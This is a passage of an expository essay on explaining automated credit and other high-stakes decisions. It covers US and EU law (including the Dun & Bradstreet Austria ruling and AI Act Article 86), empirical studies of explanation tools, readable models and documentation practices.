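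The effects test was the part of federal credit law that came closest to addressing the applicant's third question. It addressed the question only partly, because it applied only when a rule harmed a protected group, and business need was the main basis for judging the rule. An applicant can still use her notice to correct an error, plan her next application or look for signs of intentional discrimination. But under the CFPB's reading of the Act, she can no longer use the notice as a first step towards making the lender defend a neutral rule.

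In practice, the notice was always a poor first step. Selbst and Barocas point out that it covers only one person's case, so it cannot show how often the lender refuses people from different groups. It is little better at exposing intentional discrimination, because a lender that deliberately uses a proxy for race can truthfully list that proxy as its reason. The change therefore matters most to regulators and lawyers who have data on many applicants.

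The CFPB argues that the Act doesn't mention effects, and that the old rule rested on legislative history alone. That history includes the same Senate report, which said that courts could consider the effects of a creditor's practices as well as its motives. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows claims based on effects. Selbst and Barocas reported in 2018 that most federal appeals courts to consider the question had allowed them, so a court may disagree with the CFPB. Home loans also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this law allows disparate-impact claims.

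### A refused phone contract in Vienna

European data protection law starts from the decision-making process rather than a list of reasons. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. For years, lawyers disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

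A mobile operator refused a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

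An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the agency had met its obligation, although it had told her nothing new. She challenged this decision before Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert said the agency had to disclose the data it had used about CK, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said it also had to provide a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check its account. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

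The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of both how the mechanism worked and the result. The agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she could understand which of her data it had used. It had to do this even if the model was complex. It could not meet this duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. A list of a thousand weights would therefore fail this test, though the one-line loan formula might pass.

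The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the agency had used a different profile from the one it described to CK, it had to explain how it had reached the real result. This is more than Regulation B requires, since a lender can name only "length of residence" without explaining how it used that factor.

The judgment is less helpful on the applicant's other two questions. The Vienna court had asked whether CK should be told where the agency's parameters came from, which is close to asking for a training-data explanation. The Court of Justice answered with its general formula and did not address that item separately. On the third question, it cited official guidelines under which organisations should find simple ways to convey "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in a decision. Because these are alternatives, a lender could apparently give its criteria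 without its reasons for choosing them.

### Different data and trade secrets

The Court did suggest that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, from which the applicant in Taylor's system might learn that she would have got the loan if she had recently moved.

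But the Court left that decision to the Vienna court and did not rule that counterfactuals are always enough. There is also some tension between this suggestion and the Court's holding that the main purpose of explanations is to let people express their view and contest the decision, because Freiesleben, Meding and König showed that a counterfactual cannot prove that the decision about a particular person was mistaken.

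The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one. The Court ruled out such a blanket exception. A company that wants to protect a secret, or other people's data, must show the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the individual may see. CK might therefore have to rely on a judge's reading of a formula she never sees. She would still have more protection than the Wisconsin courts gave a defendant in a case about COMPAS, the reoffending tool. Górski reports that those courts accepted the maker's secrecy where the decision had a separate rationale.

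In Britain, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of the GDPR article on automated decisions with more permissive rules, months after the Court had strengthened the right in the EU (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). The EU's rules may change too, since amendments to the GDPR were still before the European Parliament in August 2026 (Kowalski, 2026, in *AI Act*).

### Article 86 of the AI Act

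The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under Article 86, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that used an AI system to make a decision about her. These explanations must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*).

The right covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for recruitment, education, public services and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

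Article 86 is broader than the GDPR right in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a machine did not make alone. If a manager at the lender had refused the loan after seeing the score of 44, the applicant could ask what part the score had played. The "main elements" of that decision might include the cut-off and the manager's own judgement, neither of which is in the formula. But the lender might be able to name the cut-off of 60 without explaining why it chose 60.

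It is hard to say whether anyone can use this right yet. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which its publisher checked against the official consolidated text. Article 86 is in a different chapter and the omnibus did not amend it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

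Two other provisions make this less useful than it sounds. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is among those postponed. A lender could argue that, until December 2027, there are no high-risk systems for the right to apply to. The omnibus also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before that date from the Act, unless the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption extends to Article 86. Public authorities must bring their systems into line by 2 August 2030, but a private lender that never substantially redesigns its model might never owe anyone an explanation under this article.

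Loan applicants may have to rely on a different law, because Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that it gives way to the Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026. Where a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the directive entitles consumers to a clear explanation of the logic and risks of the processing, and of its significance and effects on the decision. They can also express their view and ask the lender to review the decision. Because the assessment only has to involve automated processing, the lender cannot avoid these duties by having an employee approve each refusal.

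The directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and to use only information that is necessary and proportionate. The loan applicant could argue that her years at an address are not a financial circumstance, and the lender could answer that they are relevant because they help to predict repayment. Whoever is right, she could test the rule against a legal standard that an American applicant in her position lacks when no protected ground is at issue.

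### Whether a technical explanation is enough

Górski criticises how lenders meet these duties. He calls the result a "regulatory fiction", formal compliance with transparency rules that has no real effect. In his view, explanation methods serve the needs of developers, and consumers can't act on the methods' raw output or on a statement that the lender used AI.

Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, in which they defend it. A judge's mood may affect a ruling, but the judge justifies it to the parties with an argument from facts and law. If the judge consults an expert, the judgment cannot simply report that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score is in the same position and should set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual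 provisions, and the reasoning that connects them.

Górski believes existing law already requires this. One of his arguments is that the directive requires lenders to explain the "significance" and "effects" of the processing as well as its logic. This is not very convincing, because a lender can tell an applicant how much her score mattered without defending how it calculated the score. He has better support in the European guidelines on automated decisions, which suggest telling people why the organisation considers each category of data pertinent and why the profile is relevant to the decision. To answer those questions, the lender would have to give its reasons for using the address. But the guidelines are not legislation, and the Court of Justice did not adopt that list in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

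Górski does not discuss that judgment, but it partly supports his argument. Like him, the Court held that a formula is not enough, and it required more than several of the national rulings he criticises. In one of those, an Amsterdam court required only the general weights of the factors, not the reasons for the individual result. But the Court also asked for the principles "actually applied", which ties the explanation to what Górski calls the context of discovery. A persuasive argument for refusing the applicant would not meet that requirement if the model had refused her for a different reason. This is a particular danger if language models write the justifications, as he suggests they could, even with the layer of logical rules he proposes to constrain them.

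The comparison with judges is also weak in one respect, because a judge applies rules that other people made, whereas the lender chose its own formula and cut-off. The lender could write a logical letter showing that the applicant scored 44, that its policy requires 60, and that it therefore refused her. To answer her objection, it would have to defend the policy too. Górski's evidence is also limited. His studies found that lawyers struggled to interpret the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP, but they did not test whether loan applicants would do better with a legal justification.

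Another objection, made in Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking*, is that post-hoc explanations are too inaccurate to help anyone identify or overturn an unfair decision, so the right to explanation can work only if the model itself is readable. A readable model would protect the applicant from a false account of the formula, but it would not give her a reason for the address rule.

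*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes making technical explanations more useful by attaching a card to each one that states its limits, and suggests that such cards could help organisations comply with Article 86. For instance, the applicant's card could state that her counterfactual holds only until the lender refits its formula. The cards address the mistaken conclusions people draw from explanations more than Górski's complaint that people receive the wrong kind of explanation.

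*Institutionalizing explainability in credit scoring* (Bauer, Franke and colleagues, 2026) points out that current law does not define a sufficient explanation, establish how to verify its accuracy, or stop lenders from choosing the most flattering of several plausible accounts. The paper proposes a supervised intermediary that would translate a lender's model into standard disclosures, one version for consumers and one for regulators, while protecting legitimate secrets. CK spent years in court trying to find out whether the agency's account of her score was true. An intermediary could check such accounts routinely and prevent lenders from picking whichever comparison makes their decisions look best. But it would need a standard for judging the lender's rule, as well as the lender's description of it, to tell the applicant whether her address should count.

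## Adapting explanations to their audience, and testing whether they help

The intermediary proposed for credit scoring would produce two disclosures from one model, one for consumers and one for regulators. This fits a common view that technical explanations are good enough but disappoint people because nobody has put them in a form their readers can use. The practitioners' survey offers some support, since many respondents had trouble understanding the results or passing them on. On this view, the lender should use the same feature attribution for every reader and change only how it is presented.

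British guidance has asked organisations to do something similar for years. A December 2019 consultation draft by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute made it the fourth of seven steps. The organisation works out which features mattered most to the model's result, then translates this into "plain, easily understandable language to justify the outcome". Software can do the translation if the decision is fully automated, and otherwise a member of staff does it. The draft also suggests presenting explanations in layers, so that the applicant sees the most relevant points first and can open the rest.

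But translation alone cannot justify an outcome, because a lender with an indefensible rule could translate it just as clearly.

### From attribution to narrative

In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) describe XstrAI, a system in which language models write up the same attribution for patients, doctors and data scientists. They tried it on two models that predict diabetes and stroke from a few facts about a person.

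The system starts from a file called an ExplanationCard, which contains the person's data, the model's prediction, each feature's meaning and SHAP value, and rules about what the text may claim. All three versions use the same card. One language model, the Framer, plans the text for a particular audience and sets the order of the features, the tone and any cautions. The Narrator then writes the text from the card and the plan.

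A third language model, the Reviewer, compares the draft with the card. It checks that the draft:

- contains nothing that is missing from the card
- gives the direction and relative size of each contribution correctly
- describes the model's behaviour, not a diagnosis or a cause
- offers no advice on treatment, prognosis or lifestyle
- suits its reader

If the draft fails, the Reviewer returns it with instructions, at most twice. In one stroke case, a draft for the patient listed all the main features under a heading about why the model had given a positive result. The Reviewer rejected it because two of them, high blood pressure and gender, had pushed the prediction toward a negative result. This check is useful, but it only compares the text with the SHAP values, so if the background data makes those values misleading, the narrative will be misleading too.

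Musicco and colleagues then measured how well the finished texts matched the card. Another language model extracted the direction of each contribution from the texts, and the doctors' and data scientists' versions scored 1.00, a perfect match. The patients' version scored 0.70, although a text for patients produced with a single prompt scored 0.99. Some of the patients' texts may have left the direction vague instead of getting it wrong, but patients still couldn't tell from those texts which way a feature counted.

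The patients' texts also moved features that a person can change, such as body mass index, up the order by an average of 0.6 places, and moved features such as age down. Musicco and colleagues intended this so that patients would see what they could act on. However, an attribution doesn't establish that changing a feature would change the prediction. Putting body mass index first encourages patients to conclude that changing it would, even though the Reviewer's rules forbid lifestyle advice.

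Most of the other tests checked how well the texts suited their readers. Three language models, from different model families than the ones that wrote and reviewed the texts, matched every text to its intended audience. They also ranked the texts of 14 system configurations and put XstrAI first for doctors and patients and third for data scientists, although they often disagreed about the doctors' texts.

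Fifteen people also rated the texts, five for each audience, with lay people in place of patients. On a five-point scale, the lay readers' ratings averaged 4.2 for understanding the factors behind the prediction, but only 3.0 for whether the explanation had increased their trust. The doctors' ratings averaged 4.1 for trust. Higher trust is not obviously better, because the diabetes model was right only 68% of the time on data where guessing would be right about half the time. Musicco and colleagues call this survey preliminary and did not test whether anyone made better decisions or noticed the model's mistakes.

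### One attribution, three readers

The same approach works on the loan applicant's attribution. Using the comparison with the average applicant, a careful writer could present it in three ways:

| Reader | Text |
|---|---|
| Applicant | You scored 44 points and needed 60. Compared with our average applicant, you have missed one more payment, which took off 10 points, and have spent three fewer years at your address, which took off 6. Your income is average, so it made no difference to this comparison. |
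| Loan officer | Score 44, which is 16 below the cut-off. Before you send the refusal, check the two missed payments and the date she moved in, because these entries account for the whole gap between her and the average applicant. The score takes no account of why she missed the payments. |
| Auditor | Shapley values against the average applicant (income 4, missed payments 1, years at address 5, score 60): income 0, missed payments −10, address −6. They add up to −16, which gives the score of 44. Another reference case would give different values. |

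Each text suits its reader better than the bare numbers would. The officer knows which entries to check, the auditor can reproduce the calculation, and the applicant doesn't have to work out what a Shapley value is.

None of the texts gives a reason for counting years at an address, because the attribution doesn't contain one. A language model could easily supply one, such as "people who have moved recently tend to have less stable finances". A working Reviewer would reject this sentence because nothing on the card supports it. If the sentence got through, the applicant would receive a plausible reason that might have nothing to do with why the lender uses the rule. Unless someone at the lender writes the real reasons on the card, the system can only leave her question unanswered or make up an answer.

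Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that organisations should do something similar. They claim that justifications give decision subjects information they need, influence whether they accept or contest a decision, and encourage developers to think about accountability throughout a system's life. The lender would need to have reasons before good writing could help it present them.

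The applicant's text could also mislead her. It correctly states that her income made no difference to the comparison, but she may conclude from this that earning more would not help, when an extra $32,000 a year would have got her the loan.

### Correcting what readers conclude

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied mistakes of this kind by interviewing nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three explanations of one applicant's score: an attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the rest stayed the same.

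The participants generally understood what each explanation showed. They made mistakes when they used it to answer other questions, because they seldom realised that it lacked the information they needed. Four took a feature's negative contribution to show how changing that feature would affect the score. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important, and all nine judged importance from the shape or steepness of the curves. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, because people can't know what to infer from them without details that the explanations leave out.

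Giving participants more explanations didn't reliably help. When they saw all three together, some used one to confirm their misreading of another. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation often didn't correct the original mistake, because it never told people why the first explanation couldn't answer their question.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that addresses the mistake before answering. A language model identifies the user's question and compares it with a written record of what the current explanation is for, how it works and what cannot be inferred from it. If that explanation cannot answer the question, the chatbot tells the user why and offers one that can. Ordinary software, not the language model, calculates the figures. If the loan applicant asked whether a higher income would help, such a chatbot could tell her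 that the attribution only compares her with the average applicant, and then show her the counterfactual.

An online study tested the Navigator with 316 people. Each person saw either attributions or curves and was randomly assigned to one of three conditions. One group received only the explanation and a short note about it. Another used a restricted chatbot that told people when a question went beyond what the explanation could answer but did not offer another explanation. The third used the full Navigator. The chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

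Without using a chatbot, everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation contained the answers to four of the questions. The correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Explanation and type of question | Explanation only | Restricted chatbot | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, answerable | 67.6% correct | 79.2% | 80.4% |
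| Attribution, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The chatbot users also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. Some of their advantage may come from practice, since they spent about 16 minutes on the study and the first group spent 10. Practice is less likely to explain differences between the two chatbots, whose users spent almost the same time. The full Navigator's users did better on the unanswerable questions, which suggests that people learn an explanation's limits more easily when they also see where to find the answer. The chatbot users took the test straight after using the chatbot, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

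People's own ratings barely reflected these differences. The three groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand, even though one group was more than twice as good as another at recognising the explanations' limits. People who used the restricted chatbot with attributions rated the attributions as less detailed than people without a chatbot did, probably because they had learned what was missing. A lender that judged its letters by customer satisfaction might therefore drop the warnings its customers most need.

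The Navigator chooses only among methods that describe the model, so it could not give the applicant a reason for the address rule either.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can succeed in one way and fail in another. The applicant may like the lender's letter (satisfaction) without knowing what she can conclude from it (understanding). She may also get a wrong decision overturned (successful contestation) without liking the letter. A loan officer may follow the model's advice only when it is right, or follow it every time (reliance). Researchers have studied some of these outcomes much more than others. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 experimental studies, sorts the outcomes they measured into four main groups, starting with trust and reliance.

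The best summary of the evidence on decisions is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which combines 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants chose between two options, and the researchers counted how often they were right. Haag reports the results as standardised mean differences, meaning the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

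People who received AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with this help would beat about 70% of those without it. But this difference includes the benefit of the advice itself. Compared with people who received the same kind of advice without explanations, the advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). The average person with explanations would beat about 54% of those without, where 50% would mean no difference.

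Even this figure may be too high. The advantage was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but in those with a low risk it was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference, with estimates of 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

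Results varied between studies, so an explanation may still help in a particular task. The average also covers only tasks where the researchers knew the correct answer. It is good evidence against assuming that explanations will make loan officers more accurate, but it has little bearing on whether the applicant should receive an explanation.

### Whether people notice the model's mistakes

An explanation might persuade people to follow both good advice, which improves their decisions, and bad advice, which worsens them, so a small average effect could hide two larger, opposing ones. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, measured the two effects separately. They asked 200 people to judge, with advice from a model, whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half also saw SHAP explanations. The model was right 98% of the time,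 so they altered some of the input data to make it produce clear mistakes.

Over the twelve tasks, participants abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice 1.0 times on average, and corrected a mistake by following good advice 0.6 times. Explanations made the model seem more transparent, and participants who found it more transparent followed its advice more often, whether the advice was good or bad.

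The statistical analysis splits the link between perceived transparency and following bad advice into two opposing parts. Among people with equal trust in the model, those who found it more transparent followed bad advice less often. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with following bad advice. The second part was stronger (0.43 against −0.26), so overall, people who found the model more transparent followed bad advice more often.

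This is a plausible account of how an explanation can backfire, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations but only measured people's trust and sense of responsibility, in a survey after the tasks. People who had often followed the model may have decided afterwards that it deserved their trust. The correlation between seeing explanations and following bad advice was also weak, at 0.105, and could easily arise by chance among 200 people.

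An explanation's content probably matters too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI system was wrong. The same research found that misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text, and that the two together could doubly mislead people. When the picture and the text conflicted, people were more likely to question the decision. Adapting an explanation to its reader usually involves removing such conflicts to make it easier to follow, which could deprive a loan officer of the sign that something was wrong.

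### Trust, appeals and wrong rulings

People who receive a decision, unlike those who use a model to make one, can usually only accept or challenge it. Researchers at University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin studied this choice with 859 UK adults. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, some received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none.

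Explanations raised participants' confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked in general, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached the recommendation. The general explanation therefore reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the specific one, although it gives people little help in judging their own ruling.

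The researchers' analysis of why trust rose supports the same conclusion. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, thinks explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand. That is a good reason to give them. But a court can also show respect by explaining a bad ruling, so the extra trust is weak evidence that the ruling deserved it.

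It therefore matters whether the effect depended on the ruling being right. The press release mentions no comparison between correct and mistaken rulings, so its figures don't show whether it did. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people lose their cases and the court was wrong about 20 of them. Without explanations, 60 people appeal, including 12 of the 20. If explanations reduce appeals by a third in both groups, 40 people appeal, including eight of the 20, so four people who would have challenged a wrong ruling no longer do. If explanations instead helped people recognise mistakes, appeals would fall among the 80 people with correct rulings and rise among the 20 with wrong ones.

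A court could reply that discouraging hopeless appeals saves people time and money. That is true of the 80, but we can't tell from a lower average intention to appeal which group changed its mind. The study also measured what people said they would do about an imaginary case, and real litigants know far more about what happened to them and have more to lose.

### Testing whether people can challenge a decision

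None of these experiments measured whether people successfully contested a decision. Haag's meta-analysis covers people making decisions with AI, the Navigator study tested what people understood, and participants in the Dublin study reported their intentions. Even in experiments about loans, participants may take the lender's role rather than the applicant's. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025) describes an experiment in which 288 people worked with an AI-assisted loan approval system and the researchers measured accuracy, reliance and mental effort.

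A test from the applicant's side would need some decisions that the researchers knew to be wrong. They could give each participant a refused applicant's real payment history and the lender's letter. In half the cases, both missed payments would be clerical errors, so the correct score would be 64 and the lender should have approved the loan. The researchers would count how many people challenged each kind of refusal and how many wrong refusals a reviewer overturned. A good letter would increase challenges to the wrong refusals without increasing challenges to the right ones. Letters containing justifications would need the same test. If Kolarova and Schmude are right that justifications influence whether people contest a decision, a persuasive but bad justification could discourage people who ought to appeal.

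The test works for clerical errors because everyone agrees that a lender should not count payments as missed when they weren't. It would not work for the address rule. Researchers could count how many people objected, but could not score the objections as right or wrong until someone had settled what a lender may fairly consider.

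## Readable models, recorded design choices and public justification

A lender must have a good reason for counting years at an address before it can give that reason in a letter, so several proposals start before the model is finished. Some developers build models whose rules people can read, and some record why they made each choice. Other proposals require an organisation to justify a decision, or a whole system, against a stated standard.

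### Fitting a model that people can read

The loan formula is a scorecard, which gives each of a few inputs a fixed number of points. Developers often make one by fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights, but rounding can make the predictions worse. Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin designed a method that searches directly for the small whole-number points that best fit the records.

A sparse decision tree asks a few yes-or-no questions and gives the same decision to everyone who reaches the same endpoint, or leaf. One way of fitting a tree is to minimise

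share of wrong decisions + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the penalty for each extra leaf. In an invented set of 1,000 past borrowers, 120 defaulted. A hundred of the borrowers had missed two or more payments, and 70 of those defaulted. But 18 of the hundred had lived at their address for at least ten years, and 12 of those 18 repaid.

| Tree | Wrong decisions | Leaves | Total if λ = 0.01 | Total if λ = 0.005 |
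|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 120 | 1 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Refuse people with two or more missed payments | 80 | 2 | **0.100** | 0.090 |
| The same, but approve those with ten years at their address | 74 | 3 | 0.104 | **0.089** |

The best tree uses addresses with the smaller penalty but not with the larger one. Anyone can read either tree, but an applicant who sees only the finished tree can't tell that the developer's choice of penalty, λ, determined whether her address mattered.

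An additive model replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

score = base + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(years at address)

The Explainable Boosting Machine, a program from Microsoft, builds these curves over thousands of rounds. It uses one input to fit a very small tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of the result to that input's curve, and moves on to the next input. It can also add a few terms for pairs of inputs. A developer can then plot each curve and look for anything odd, such as the dip after the first few months at an address in the scoring system Winnie Taylor described.

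### Rudin's case against opaque models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that developers should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and build readable ones instead. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the model in the other 10%.

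Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data are tables of meaningful inputs such as credit files. Many models often predict about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is readable. Developers who can read a model can spot mistakes in the data and correct them, which may make the final model more accurate.

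One of Rudin's examples concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. She and others used records from Florida to fit a list of three rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model when a readable one performs as well. Her milder alternative would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. The milder rule would take little effort to follow, and a regulator could use the reports to see how much accuracy a lender gains from an opaque model. Her argument is weaker for photographs or letters, because a single pixel or word means little on its own.

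Evidence on tabular data mostly supports her, although opaque models often keep a small lead. In 2024, Sven Kruschel and others compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, using 68,500 training runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets launched in 2025, the Explainable Boosting Machine ranked below well-tuned gradient boosting. Opaque models have also improved. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2025, TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables before it is used on real ones, beat tuned boosting on datasets of up to 10,000 rows.

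What a lender would lose by using a readable model for its own applicants may differ from these averages. The lender can measure the difference by fitting both kinds of model to its own records. If the opaque model prevents one more default per thousand loans, the lender still has to decide whether that benefit justifies using a rule that its staff and customers can't check.

A readable rule may still have no good defence. The Florida list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no earlier offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. Any defendant can see this, which is an advantage over COMPAS, but someone would still have to argue that a court may treat men and women differently in this way. The philosophers Muralidharan and Savulescu distinguish an algorithm's transparency from its justifiability, by which they mean its ability to help people understand why its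 decision is correct. They argue that justifiability does more than transparency to help people contest decisions and plan around them.

### Writing the reasons down

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that an input's weight reflects choices people made during development. Those people therefore need to record their reasons while they still remember them. For the loan model, they decided to predict default rather than profit, chose which past borrowers to include, selected three inputs and set the cut-off at 60. They could record their reasons in three kinds of document.

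A datasheet describes a dataset through its creators' answers to a list of questions, including why they collected the data, what it contains, how they cleaned it and what it should not be used for. Timnit Gebru and others proposed the idea in 2018. A loan officer filling one in might have remembered the factory closure behind three of the defaults among the ten borrowers with short tenancies.

A model card describes a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and others proposed a template in 2019 that covers intended uses, limits and accuracy for different groups of people. It also includes the developers' reasons for choosing their decision thresholds, so the manager who picked 60 would have to explain that choice.

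An assurance argument comes from safety engineering. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The lender's main claim might be that it is acceptable to count years at an address, supported by three smaller ones:

- the address reduces defaults among new applicants
- no other available input would do so at less cost to people who move
- the rule does not disadvantage any group more than the lender's policy allows

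For the first claim, suppose the lender tests its formula on 10,000 loans that it made before adopting the formula, and compares it with a version that ignores the address. It sets each version to approve 8,000 of the borrowers. The version without the address approves 400 people who had defaulted, and the version with it approves 376, a difference of three per thousand. This difference arises because the address rule replaces 220 recent movers with 220 people who had lived longer at their addresses. Forty of the movers had defaulted, compared with 16 of their replacements, but the other 180 movers had repaid.

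The lender has no evidence for the second claim. It never tested how long applicants had held their jobs, because checking would have cost money. A datasheet and a model card could both be complete without revealing this gap, but a reviewer reading an assurance argument would see that the claim had no evidence attached. The argument can't determine whether 24 fewer defaults are worth turning away 180 people who would have repaid, but it gives the lender and the applicant the same figures to argue about.

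### What developers leave blank

Most developers who publish models record much less than this. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models uploaded to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, by October 2022. Only 32,111, about 43%, had a model card, though those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained.

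| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A section of a model card may contain little information. Liang and colleagues found a description of the training data in only 32.7% of the training sections, or about a quarter of all cards. About 30% of the limitations sections discussed limits of the data, which is about 5% of all cards. None of the usual sections is specifically for explaining the reasons behind design choices.

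The figures are four years old, and many of the uploaders were probably hobbyists with no reason to document anything. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller and more recent review, examined 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% included evaluation metrics, roughly 60% listed uses to avoid and only about 20% included anything about interpretability. The two reviews chose and scored their cards differently, so the higher figures don't show that documentation has improved. For large developers, Smith and colleagues cite a Stanford index that rates companies on 100 indicators of transparency. The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the index also changed some indicators and added companies in that period. Neither the reviews nor the index covers the private records of banks.

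Automation helps with some gaps. In Liang and colleagues' sample, model-training software generated 542 of the 639 environmental sections from a standard template. Such software can measure the energy a training run consumed, but it cannot determine why a manager chose 60.

The same study also suggests that a model card can be thorough without giving the reasons for design choices. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, averaging 40 minutes and about 600 words for each. Weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with those of similar models. Empty cards are hard to excuse when a detailed one takes so little time. But someone who documents other people's models can describe what the models do and seldom knows why their developers built them that way.

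### Reasons written to fit the outcome

A lender that kept no records can still write some after an applicant complains. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) warn that a justification may be strategic, giving reasons the recipient will accept instead of the true ones. They imagine a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires locally to support the local economy, but it may be using addresses to exclude poorer applicants or ethnic minorities.

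A vague justification is also hard to distinguish from an excuse. In another example from Tajouri and colleagues, a lender defends its minimum income by saying it used statistical models and regulatory guidelines to balance financial inclusion with responsible lending. They count this as a justification because a reasonable person could accept the reasons. But the lender could have said the same about a minimum of €900 a month or €1,500, so its statement doesn't explain why it chose its figure.

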